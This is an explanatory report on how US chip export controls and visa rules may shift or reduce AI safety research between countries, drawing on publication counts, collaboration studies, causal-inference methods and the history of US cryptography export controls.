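# How Chip Export Controls and Visa Restrictions Change Who Does AI Safety Research, and Where

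## How export and visa rules reach AI safety research

Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. Visa restrictions limit which foreigners may enter a country. The United States has used both in its competition with China over artificial intelligence (AI), and both affect AI safety researchers. A researcher who cannot buy an advanced chip, use a leading AI model or get a visa may switch to a topic that needs less computing, move to another country, find other collaborators, or stop. Together, these choices determine whether the rules move safety research between countries or reduce it.

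No published study appears to directly measure how chip controls affect AI safety research. The available evidence concerns AI research in general, software developers, scientific collaboration and earlier controls on other technologies, so any conclusion about safety research is an inference.

### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, including testing them for dangerous abilities. Its definition varies between datasets. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines it broadly as research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend in real conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes robustness to hostile inputs, explainability, alignment with human values, bias and monitoring, but excludes most work on privacy, most public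 policy research and general improvements in accuracy or efficiency. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier to imitate their judgments across its English-language AI articles. ETO calls the resulting figures estimates.

Other organisations count far less work as safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers only work on large-scale misuse and accident risks, and found 61 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Concordia AI, which follows safety work in China, collects "frontier" safety papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. A restriction could plausibly shrink a narrow count but barely change a broad one, because work on bias in a small model needs few chips, whereas testing whether a leading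 model could help someone build a weapon requires access to that model.

### The four inputs

A country's research capacity consists of its researchers and the compute and models they can access. Safety research needs all three, as well as exchange between researchers.

Compute is the processing power available for training, running and testing AI models. To find out whether a safety method still works in a large model, a team has to train or adjust one. When compute is scarce, researchers may change topic. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the US chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them cheaply and adjusting them with less computation. They present this as an association. A similar shift could remove safety work from the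 data, because a researcher who moved from robustness to general efficiency would still publish on AI but would drop out of ETO's safety count.

Access to strong models is a separate matter from access to chips, because a researcher can test a model without owning the chips it runs on. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has released the trained parameters. Many leading US models are closed, and users can reach them only through the company's servers. OpenAI, for example, does not offer this access to users in China. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers get around such restrictions in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Of 92 projects that used commercial models for papers at two 2024 conferences, 21 had gone through unofficial resellers. A wider search found 17 resellers and 187 papers, and most of the papers' authors worked in places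 where access is restricted, such as China.

Zhang and colleagues then audited three of the resellers. Eleven of the 24 model connections they tested failed a check designed to identify a model from its answers. Some harmfulness scores were lower than on the official service, and others were nearly twice as high. A team measuring how easily a named model gives dangerous answers may therefore have measured a different model. Export law is only part of the reason researchers use resellers, since companies also set their own regional limits and some researchers want to save money.

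Trained people are the third input. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research showing that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. The figure is a few years old and covers all of AI, but it gives a sense of how many careers a visa rule aimed at Chinese graduates could affect.

Sanctions rules can easily disrupt exchange, meaning reviewing, presenting and writing together, as happened at NeurIPS, one of the main annual AI conferences. In March 2026 its organisers published a rule that would have barred papers from anyone at an organisation under US sanctions. They reversed it soon after China's largest federation for technology professionals began a boycott, Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had linked to a sanctions tool much broader than the law required.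 The corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organisations on a US list of blocked persons, along with their affiliates. Even after the reversal, CAST, an influential Chinese science organisation, still refuses to credit papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

Visa rules also affect how researchers exchange ideas. NeurIPS (2025) added a second site in Mexico City for about 500 people, citing attendees' visa difficulties and rapidly growing attendance.

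### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Its chip controls affect what hardware researchers can get, while immigration rules affect where they can work.

| Tool | What it does | Inputs it mainly touches |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Requires permission to send a controlled item or knowledge abroad | Compute, and in some cases models |
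| Deemed export rule | Extends licensing to knowledge released to foreigners inside the country | People, exchange |
| Fundamental research exclusion | Frees research meant for open publication from export controls | Exchange, which it protects |
| Entity List | Requires licences for dealings with named foreign organisations | Compute, exchange |
| Entry ban | Keeps a class of foreigners out of the country | People, exchange |

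An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign destination or person. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average. For chips above set performance thresholds bound for China, refusal was a bigger problem than delay, because from 2022 BIS presumed that it would deny those applications. It eased that policy for certain chips in January 2026. That year, an order also applied controls to two of Anthropic's Claude models.

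If a US company shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule exempts US permanent residents and generally classifies other people with ties to several countries by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

The 2022 chip controls did not cover deemed exports. In *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned that US companies could therefore reveal the covered technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. BIS and the other agencies involved had concluded that requiring a licence could harm American innovation. A Chinese researcher who needs advanced chips faces fewer obstacles in the United States than in China, so chip controls on their own give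 that researcher a reason to emigrate, but moving to the United States depends on getting a visa.

Published papers are usually free of export controls because of the fundamental research exclusion. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, section 734.8 of its regulations, exempts results that researchers intend to publish, provided scientists ordinarily share that kind of work and the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions on it. The policy goes back at least to a directive from President Reagan, under which the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (announcement held by the Reagan Library, 1985). The neighbouring section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also allows researchers to send drafts to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and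 organisers of open conferences. Encryption code is a partial exception (BIS, *Deemed Exports FAQs*).

The exclusion covers only information, so a chip remains a controlled good however openly its owner publishes. It also doesn't cover controlled technology that someone gives researchers for their work. A lab in Beijing can read an American paper on testing a model for dangerous abilities, but a US seller may need a licence to ship the lab the chips needed to repeat the test. A company that keeps its safety results proprietary loses the exclusion for them and may need a licence to share them abroad, depending on what they contain and who receives them.

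The Entity List names foreign organisations, including universities, to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. BIS added 142 names in 2025. BIS tells companies in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) that they may still work with a listed university as long as the project stays within fundamental research, though data used in the project may be controlled. A listed university's employees share its status, but its students do not. BIS nonetheless calls any dealings with a listed organisation a "Red Flag" that warrants caution. A cautious university lawyer could well take that as a reason to decline a project that the law allows.

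An entry ban takes effect earlier than any of these. It refuses visas or admission to a class of people, such as citizens of one country or graduates of particular institutions, even if their research is open. The fundamental research exclusion would protect a paper they wrote in an American laboratory, but it does not exempt them from the ban.

### Displacement and loss

When a restriction reduces research in one country, that research may move to another country (displacement) or no longer be done anywhere (loss). Displaced research often goes to a third country, meaning one that neither imposes the restriction nor is its main target.

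Shares of world output can hide the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction halves the output of its target.

| | Imposing country | Target | Third country | World total | Third country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 papers | 200 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| After, all loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| After, all displacement | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 50% |

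In the middle row, the third country's share has risen by one-third, although its researchers wrote as many papers as before. This rise could be mistaken for evidence that the country was attracting safety research, even though nobody had moved. Reports of shares should therefore include absolute counts. Even counts may mislead in a growing field, because a country can lose papers it would otherwise have produced without its count falling.

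### Counting papers and following careers

The most common measure counts papers by their authors' listed affiliations. ETO's *Research Almanac* assigns an article to a country if at least one author lists an organisation there, regardless of nationality. In ETO's own example, a professor raised in Chicago who moves from Texas to Tokyo starts adding to Japan's count. Similarly, a Chinese citizen at an American university counts for the United States, and if she loses her visa and takes a post in Singapore, her later papers count for Singapore. Readers often confuse affiliation with nationality, and the wording of summaries is not always clear. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* refers to "American authors", while its later *Still a drop in the bucket* refers to "authors from American organizations".

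ETO counts an article with authors in two countries once for each country. If an American and a Chinese researcher each publish an article alone instead of one together, both national counts stay the same and the world total rises by one, so only the co-authorship figures show that they stopped working together. ETO's data also omit unpublished work and articles without an English title or abstract, so a Chinese group that switched to Chinese-language journals would appear to have stopped publishing.

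Tracking careers shows more directly what happened to people. Analysts use CVs or the affiliations on papers to follow the same individuals from their degrees through successive jobs, and can see who moved, changed field or stopped publishing. The method is laborious, common names are hard to match, and analysts often have to guess nationality from where someone took a first degree.

### Difference-in-differences

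Neither method shows what would have happened without the rule. For that, economists often use difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Take invented numbers of safety papers per year:

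| | Before the rule | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected universities | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Comparison universities | 60 | 85 | +25 |

The estimated effect is (90 − 80) − (85 − 60) = 10 − 25 = −15 papers a year. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 10. The method assumes that without the rule the affected universities would also have added 25 papers and reached 105. If growth is better described in percentages, they would have grown by about 42 per cent to 113, and the estimated shortfall would be 23. The choice between these assumptions can matter a good deal in a field growing as fast as AI.

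Jin and colleagues compared China-associated and US-associated software projects related to language models around major US policy events. The weekly number of forks (copies that developers make to build on a project) rose by 0.143 per China-associated project and by 0.012 per US-associated one, a difference of 0.131. This suggests that Chinese developers turned to open software when access to chips became less certain, but it does not measure effects on safety research.

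The central assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Nobody can test this directly, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out, because nobody can observe how the affected group would have changed without the rule. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting them and reporting how far the result would change if the trends had diverged. The method also assumes that the affected group does not react before the rule takes effect, as a laboratory would by stockpiling chips ahead of an expected ban. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) states this assumption, called no anticipation, alongside parallel trends.

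The growth of China's own AI research is probably the most serious problem for studies of US restrictions. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI output rose sharply relative to US output and that China now publishes more AI papers than any other country. Suppose Chinese universities would have added 40 papers without a rule but actually added 25, and the comparison group also added 25. A study comparing the two groups would then estimate an effect of zero, although the rule prevented 15 papers.

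The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because its effects would cancel out only if it had hit both groups equally. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, well after most Western countries had reopened. A fall in joint papers or student travel over those years could therefore come from American policy, closed borders or both. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the chip controls, also changed what AI researchers everywhere wanted to study.

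Displacement can distort the comparison. If researchers who produce 10 papers a year move from the affected group to the comparison group, the first group's output falls by 10 and the second's rises by 10. The estimated effect is then −20 papers a year, although total output has not changed. A careful study would choose comparison countries that few of the affected researchers move to. Such countries are hard to find because displaced researchers often look for jobs in the places with the most similar research.

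## Which countries publish AI safety research, and with whom

In all three editions of ETO's count, American organisations publish the most AI safety papers, followed by Chinese organisations. The American share fell from 40 per cent in the first edition to 21 per cent in the third, but at least part of the fall comes from changes in ETO's data, so it is weak evidence of any real decline.

### The American share in three editions

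Each edition covers six years of papers. ETO published the first in April 2024 and moved the window forward by a year in 2025. It moved the window forward again for the third edition, which is on a site last updated in August 2026.

| Years covered | Total papers | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited papers | Chinese share of top-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
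| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Top-cited papers are the most-cited 10 per cent of each year's papers. The total in the last row is the US count of 11,829 papers divided by the US share of 21 per cent.

The US figures in the second and third editions are inconsistent. In the second edition, the US share is 30 per cent of about 45,000 papers, or about 13,500. The third edition drops 2018, adds 2024 and otherwise covers the same years, yet it has 1,671 fewer US papers. If nothing else had changed, American organisations would have published about 1,700 fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018, but ETO reports that US output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Rounding does not explain the gap, because 29.5 per cent of 44,500 is more than 13,100. The figures for top-cited US papers are also inconsistent, falling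 from 1,980 (44 per cent of 4,500) in the second edition to 1,643 in the third.

ETO must therefore have removed American papers from the years both editions cover, or stopped assigning them to the United States. If US output grew at a steady rate, the US count lost roughly 2,800 papers, nearly a quarter of the earlier count for 2019–2023.

The American count probably fell because ETO rebuilt its database. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes changes to the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), the collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles behind its counts. ETO replaced its suppliers' records of authors' organisations with results from its own matching system, which lowered some publication counts. It also removed a commercial source, Web of Science, and lost about 7 per cent of its articles. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, and 7 per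 cent of 13,500 is fewer than 1,000 papers, so the new matching system probably accounts for more of the American fall. The change log in ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus dates the rebuild to 16 October 2025, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the third edition uses the rebuilt corpus.

The earlier fall, from 40 to 30 per cent, is also suspicious. Between the first two editions, the total rose by about 15,000 papers and the US count by about 1,500. American organisations would have supplied a tenth of the net increase after supplying two-fifths of the earlier papers. That is an abrupt change for a window that moved by one year. ETO called its numbers "fuzzy estimates" when it compared the two editions.

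Papers without a recorded country lower every country's share because the world total includes them, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac. There are probably many such papers. The ten leading countries in the third edition have about 31,800 papers between them, even with joint papers counted more than once, which leaves at least 24,000 of the 56,000. Japan is tenth with 931 papers, so it would take more than 25 other countries, each publishing as much as Japan, to account for the rest.

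The classifier adds its own errors. In ETO's tests, staff who read the papers it labelled as safety research judged 73 per cent of the labels correct, and the classifier found 80 per cent of the safety papers in the sample. Wrongly included papers partly offset missed ones in a total, but these errors would distort a comparison between countries if the classifier handled one country's topics or vocabulary worse than another's. People also found the boundary hard to draw. Two readers who independently judged the same 256 articles agreed on 75 per cent of them.

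### Growth since 2019

Comparing years within the latest edition avoids the breaks between editions. The table below gives ETO's figures for seven of the leading countries. The last column is each country's top-cited papers divided by all its safety papers.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited papers | Top-cited share of own papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
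| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19% |

American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. Chinese output multiplied by 4.65 and American output by 1.66, so the ratio of Chinese to American papers rose 2.8-fold in five years. If both countries grew at steady rates, American organisations went from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese organisations from about 460 to 2,100. At those rates, the two would have been nearly level in 2025. China's figure was 12 per cent in all three editions, so it does not reflect this change.

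Chinese safety papers were also about as likely as American ones to be among the top-cited, so the United States leads in top-cited work almost entirely because it publishes more. The average American paper still has more citations (48, against 36 for a Chinese one). India's growth started from a very low base, perhaps 65 papers in 2019. Singapore is not in the top ten by volume but ranks seventh for top-cited papers, with 165, which means more than 17 per cent of its safety papers were top-cited.

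These growth rates do not show how export controls affected research output, because they compare only 2019 with 2024, and the US chip controls on China began in between, in October 2022. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period, but the figure would be the same whether most of that growth came before the controls or after them.

Adding a comparison country does not help much. Germany's count grew by 139 per cent, so a difference-in-differences calculation on these figures would imply that the controls added 226 percentage points to China's growth. That is implausible, because China's AI research was already expanding quickly before 2022, and India, which was not the main target of the controls, grew faster still. Chinese growth might have been higher without the controls, or the controls might have had no effect on the count, since much of the work it includes needs few chips.

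China is weaker in safety research than in AI research as a whole. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of all AI publications in 2025 at nearly 36 per cent, and the combined share of the United States and the European Union at less than 25 per cent. Hung splits credit for each joint paper among the countries involved, whereas ETO gives each country full credit, so these shares are not directly comparable with ETO's. ETO's figures for research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, allow a fairer comparison. China has 19 per cent of that research and the United States 18 per cent, while in safety research China has 12 per cent and the United States 21 per cent.

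China has so many AI researchers that its safety research could grow considerably if some of them switched to the topic. A reader of national totals could easily mistake that growth for displacement, even though no researcher had crossed a border.

### Conference papers and headcounts

Two other measures of the field use narrower definitions. One, from 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025), based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety research and put most work on fairness, explainability and factual accuracy into other categories.

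| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The steepest rise came after 2022, when both the chip controls and ChatGPT were new. The field grew almost eightfold in two years, so any study of the controls that used these conferences would have to separate a modest policy effect from that growth. Robustness to hostile inputs was the largest area until 2022, but interpretability, the study of how models work internally, overtook it in 2023. Only 55 papers over the whole period covered tests for dangerous capabilities, the kind of work for which access to strong models matters most.

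The published results break the papers down by topic, organisation and funder, but not by country. The list of papers is public, so someone could add the authors' affiliations and count the papers by country. Such counts might soon show fewer Chinese papers from NeurIPS even if Chinese research has not declined. According to The Wire China, the sanctions dispute at the conference underlined China's need for an AI research ecosystem independent of the United States, and the refusal of CAST, the Chinese science organisation, to credit NeurIPS 2026 papers gives Chinese scientists a reason to submit elsewhere.

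A September 2025 headcount estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. It used a list of organisations and their estimated staff numbers, compiled through web searches and an AI research tool. The list does not give each organisation's country. Its technical part includes one Chinese university group, at Peking University, with an estimated ten people. Counting only that group, China would have less than 2 per cent of the world's technical safety researchers, compared with 12 per cent of papers in the ETO count.

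The figure is low mostly because the list covers organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, and misses many academics who do safety research in ordinary computer science departments. A reader who works in the field pointed out that many Chinese groups were also missing, including some that call themselves safety institutes. The estimate is useful for tracking the growth of a community centred on American and British organisations, but it cannot show whether researchers moved between countries.

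### Who writes with whom

A restriction can break up research partnerships without changing national output. The most direct evidence on safety partnerships is in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which uses ETO's data on joint papers. It finds that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and kept that place in every later year examined. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author.

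China therefore remained the main partner through several years of worsening relations, including the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018. The series ends too early to show the effect of the chip controls, which began in October 2022. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their last full year is 2022. Papers take months to write and publish, so few projects that the controls disrupted could have affected that year's figures.

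An updated series would help, but its figures may not be comparable with the old ones, because the current version of ETO's *CAT*, the online tracker that supplied the data, dates from December 2025, after the corpus rebuild. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the joint-paper data also omit any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year. A partnership that shrank from 30 safety papers to 20 would disappear from the data, which matters little for the United States and China but a good deal for smaller countries.

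Across AI as a whole, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 9,660 joint US–China papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, compared with 3,560 joint US–UK papers. According to ETO, joint US–China AI papers rose by about 3 per cent that year, while the two countries' joint papers across all fields fell. Knight, writing for WIRED, found collaboration between US and Chinese labs in 134 of 4,497 NeurIPS papers in 2024 (3.0 per cent) and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 (2.7 per cent). Because the NeurIPS figures cover only one conference in two years after the chip controls began, they cannot show what the controls changed.

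Large countries would write many papers together even if researchers chose their partners at random. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to remove this effect of size. They took nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and linked countries whose researchers had written together. For each year they then generated 500 random networks in which every country kept, on average, the same number of partner countries and the same number of joint papers, but with different partners. The comparison gives each pair of countries a score:

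z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

If two countries wrote 800 papers together and the random networks averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, their score would be −2. If they later wrote 1,000 together, but the average had risen to 1,500 and the standard deviation to 150, their score would be about −3.3. Their joint output would have grown by a quarter but would be further below what their size predicts.

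Gallo and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together since 2008 than those in any other pair of countries. The number kept rising, but more slowly than expected from random networks. A similar gap opened in how often researchers in each country cited the other's work.

Other countries moved in different directions between 2000 and 2021:

| Change in ties | Countries |
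|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

"Closer" here refers to the change in the scores for joint papers and citations, so a country can move away from the United States and still work with it a great deal, as India does. In 2017–2021, the United States had stronger ties than chance predicts with 46 countries, while China had such ties with 17.

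The US–China gap began to widen in the 2000s, long before the chip controls or the China Initiative, so neither policy can have started it. Rivalry may not be the main cause either. Gallo and colleagues found that the countries with the most AI papers were generally drifting apart, including the most productive members of the European Union, even though countries such as France and Germany have no chip controls against each other. Part of the US–China gap could arise because researchers in large, growing research systems find more partners at home or in smaller neighbouring countries.

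The study covers all of AI, and its collaboration data end in 2021. It compares actual collaboration with random choice of partners, not with a world without restrictions. The gap between US–China collaboration and that benchmark was already widening, so a study attributing further widening after 2022 to the restrictions would have to show that the pace had increased.

### Do joint papers have more impact?

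If American and Chinese researchers do better work together, a rule that separates them could reduce the quality of research even when both keep publishing. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) examined more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. The study assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory. It then compared papers that had a co-author in the other country with papers that did not, matching them by year, team size and the last author's institution. It measured impact by citations in the first two years.

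Chinese-led papers with American co-authors were cited more than those without throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no citation advantage in the first decade but a clear one in the last five years. The advantage remained when AlShebli and colleagues excluded citations from the authors' own countries. A higher share of joint papers also appeared at the leading AI conferences.

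Joint papers are well established to receive more citations, but nobody knows how many of the extra citations would disappear if a rule prevented the collaboration, because researchers choose their partners and projects. A laboratory head with a very promising idea may find it easier to attract a collaborator abroad, and the paper might have done just as well without one. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing joint and other papers by the same last author, and the result held. The comparison accounts for differences between laboratory heads, but the same person may still save foreign partners for the best projects or the strongest students. Authors in two countries can also share a paper through two professional networks, which can raise citations without making the research better.

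In a more exploratory comparison, American-led work had a larger citation advantage with Chinese co-authors than with co-authors from any other country. Chinese-led work had a larger advantage with co-authors from India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada than with American ones. The United States may therefore have more to lose from a separation than China, though AlShebli and colleagues say this needs further study.

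Their findings on migration are more relevant to visa rules. The United States and China were each the largest source of AI scientists moving to the other. Among US-based scientists who had moved from China, 42 per cent worked with co-authors in China afterwards, compared with 1.5 per cent of similar US-based scientists who had not. Among China-based scientists, 54 per cent of those who had moved from the United States worked with co-authors there afterwards, compared with 2.8 per cent of similar scientists who had not. Over the ten years after a move, the share working with co-authors in the country they had left rose from 45 to 51 per cent for scientists who had gone to the United States, and fell from 57 to about 36 per cent for those who had gone to China.

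A visa refusal keeps one researcher out and could also prevent joint papers for a decade or more. Scientists with contacts in another country are more likely to move between that country and their own, which may explain part of the gap in joint papers between those who move and those who don't. But the gap is so large, even among scientists with similar career lengths and publication records, that moving probably does create or preserve many of these links.

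### Research that the counts leave out

Chinese-language papers are the largest known omission. ETO says that Chinese policies have made data on them hard to obtain, and that earlier versions of its corpus covered China-based journals better. A drop in ETO's count of Chinese papers could therefore be due to worse coverage alone.

Chinese policy may also have changed where scientists publish. AlShebli and colleagues point to rules for evaluating researchers, released by China's science ministry in 2020, that encourage publication in domestic journals. ETO's data do not cover many of these journals. Concordia AI's list of Chinese safety papers provides a partial check on ETO's data, though it uses a narrower definition of safety research.

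Companies leave some of their safety work unpublished, and ETO cannot estimate how much. Paper counts seem to represent the developers of the strongest models poorly. In ETO's ranking of companies, Microsoft has 326 safety papers and IBM has 241, while Tencent leads the Chinese companies with 162. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although 76 papers are enough for tenth place. Both companies study the safety of their models before release, but they publish much of that work in company reports or not at all. If export rules made them more cautious about sharing safety results with foreigners, a count of journal and conference papers would barely change.

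Governments also test models. Bucknall and colleagues describe a joint exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, and a trial in which an international network of such institutes tested models together. This work may produce a technical report, a private briefing for officials or a conversation with the developer, any of which may not appear in a database of scholarly articles. Paper counts could therefore understate British safety research in particular, because the UK AI Security Institute had the largest technical team in the 2025 headcount, with an estimated 50 people.

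## Cryptography under US export controls, 1976 to 2000

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret and prove who sent it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government controlled encryption exports under much the same rules as weapons. Companies and volunteer programmers responded by doing some of their work abroad. Academic research seems to have moved far less, probably because researchers could publish papers even when they could not freely send software.

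The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was the main legal basis for US controls on cryptography exports. Under it, the State Department kept a Munitions List, and anyone exporting a listed item needed a licence. The list covered encryption devices, encryption software and "technical data", meaning knowledge of how such products work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, judged how each export would affect national security. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of cryptography policy by an expert committee of the National Research Council, identifies two aims. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, and to see and influence commercial products before companies sold them overseas.

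### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can tap. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the NSA accepted that they had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified.

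In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium. He warned that the society and its authors might face prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship, and that a Senate committee concluded Meyer had acted on his own.

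Because of Meyer's letter, Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but recommended that Hellman's two students not give their own talks, since the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. At the symposium in October, Hellman presented the students' work while they stood on stage. The government took no action.

Officials had stronger powers over inventions. After George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. The Patent Office withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests.

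The NSA also reviewed grant applications. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian research funder, that openly publishing the likely results of two proposals would seriously harm national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a widely used public-key system. The NSF funded both, but if any of Adleman's results might need classification, his grant required him to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this requirement's wording and negotiated different wording. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

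Inman tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but it had no political support. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then proposed voluntary review. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and they could ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

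Two objections in 46 papers is a low rate, but it excludes any research the system discouraged, such as topics researchers dropped or manuscripts they never sent in. Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. Wallerstein described a field of a few dozen researchers producing fewer than 100 papers a year, with a government agency that understood the work. AI safety research is already much larger, with 999 papers at just two conferences in 2026. Voluntary review of cryptography lasted about a decade and, as Inman recalled, broke down because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

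### The 40-bit limit

In February 1980 the State Department's munitions office told exporters that they needed approval to disclose cryptographic technical data to foreigners at academic meetings or in informal discussions, but not to publish it in the United States. Basic theoretical research was exempt. A mathematician could publish a practical method in a US journal with foreign subscribers but need permission to explain it to a visiting foreign student. The National Research Council found that the government generally did not enforce these rules, although they were so broad that people could be in legal danger without knowing it.

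Software was subject to more practical control. From 1992, companies could export mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's easier rules if the programs used one of two approved encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

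| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

An attacker would need about half these times on average. Larger organisations could use more computers, so the 56-bit limit in some later export rules gave less protection than the table suggests. The committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

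The limit also weakened security inside the United States, where the law allowed any strength of encryption. Netscape, the maker of a popular web browser, let people download a 40-bit version and sold a stronger one in a box. The download was more convenient, so more Americans used the weak version. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking computer users' identities, removed all its cryptographic code to avoid breaking the rules. Officials had meant to exempt products that only checked identity, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages. Nobody had obtained a formal ruling on a version without that feature.

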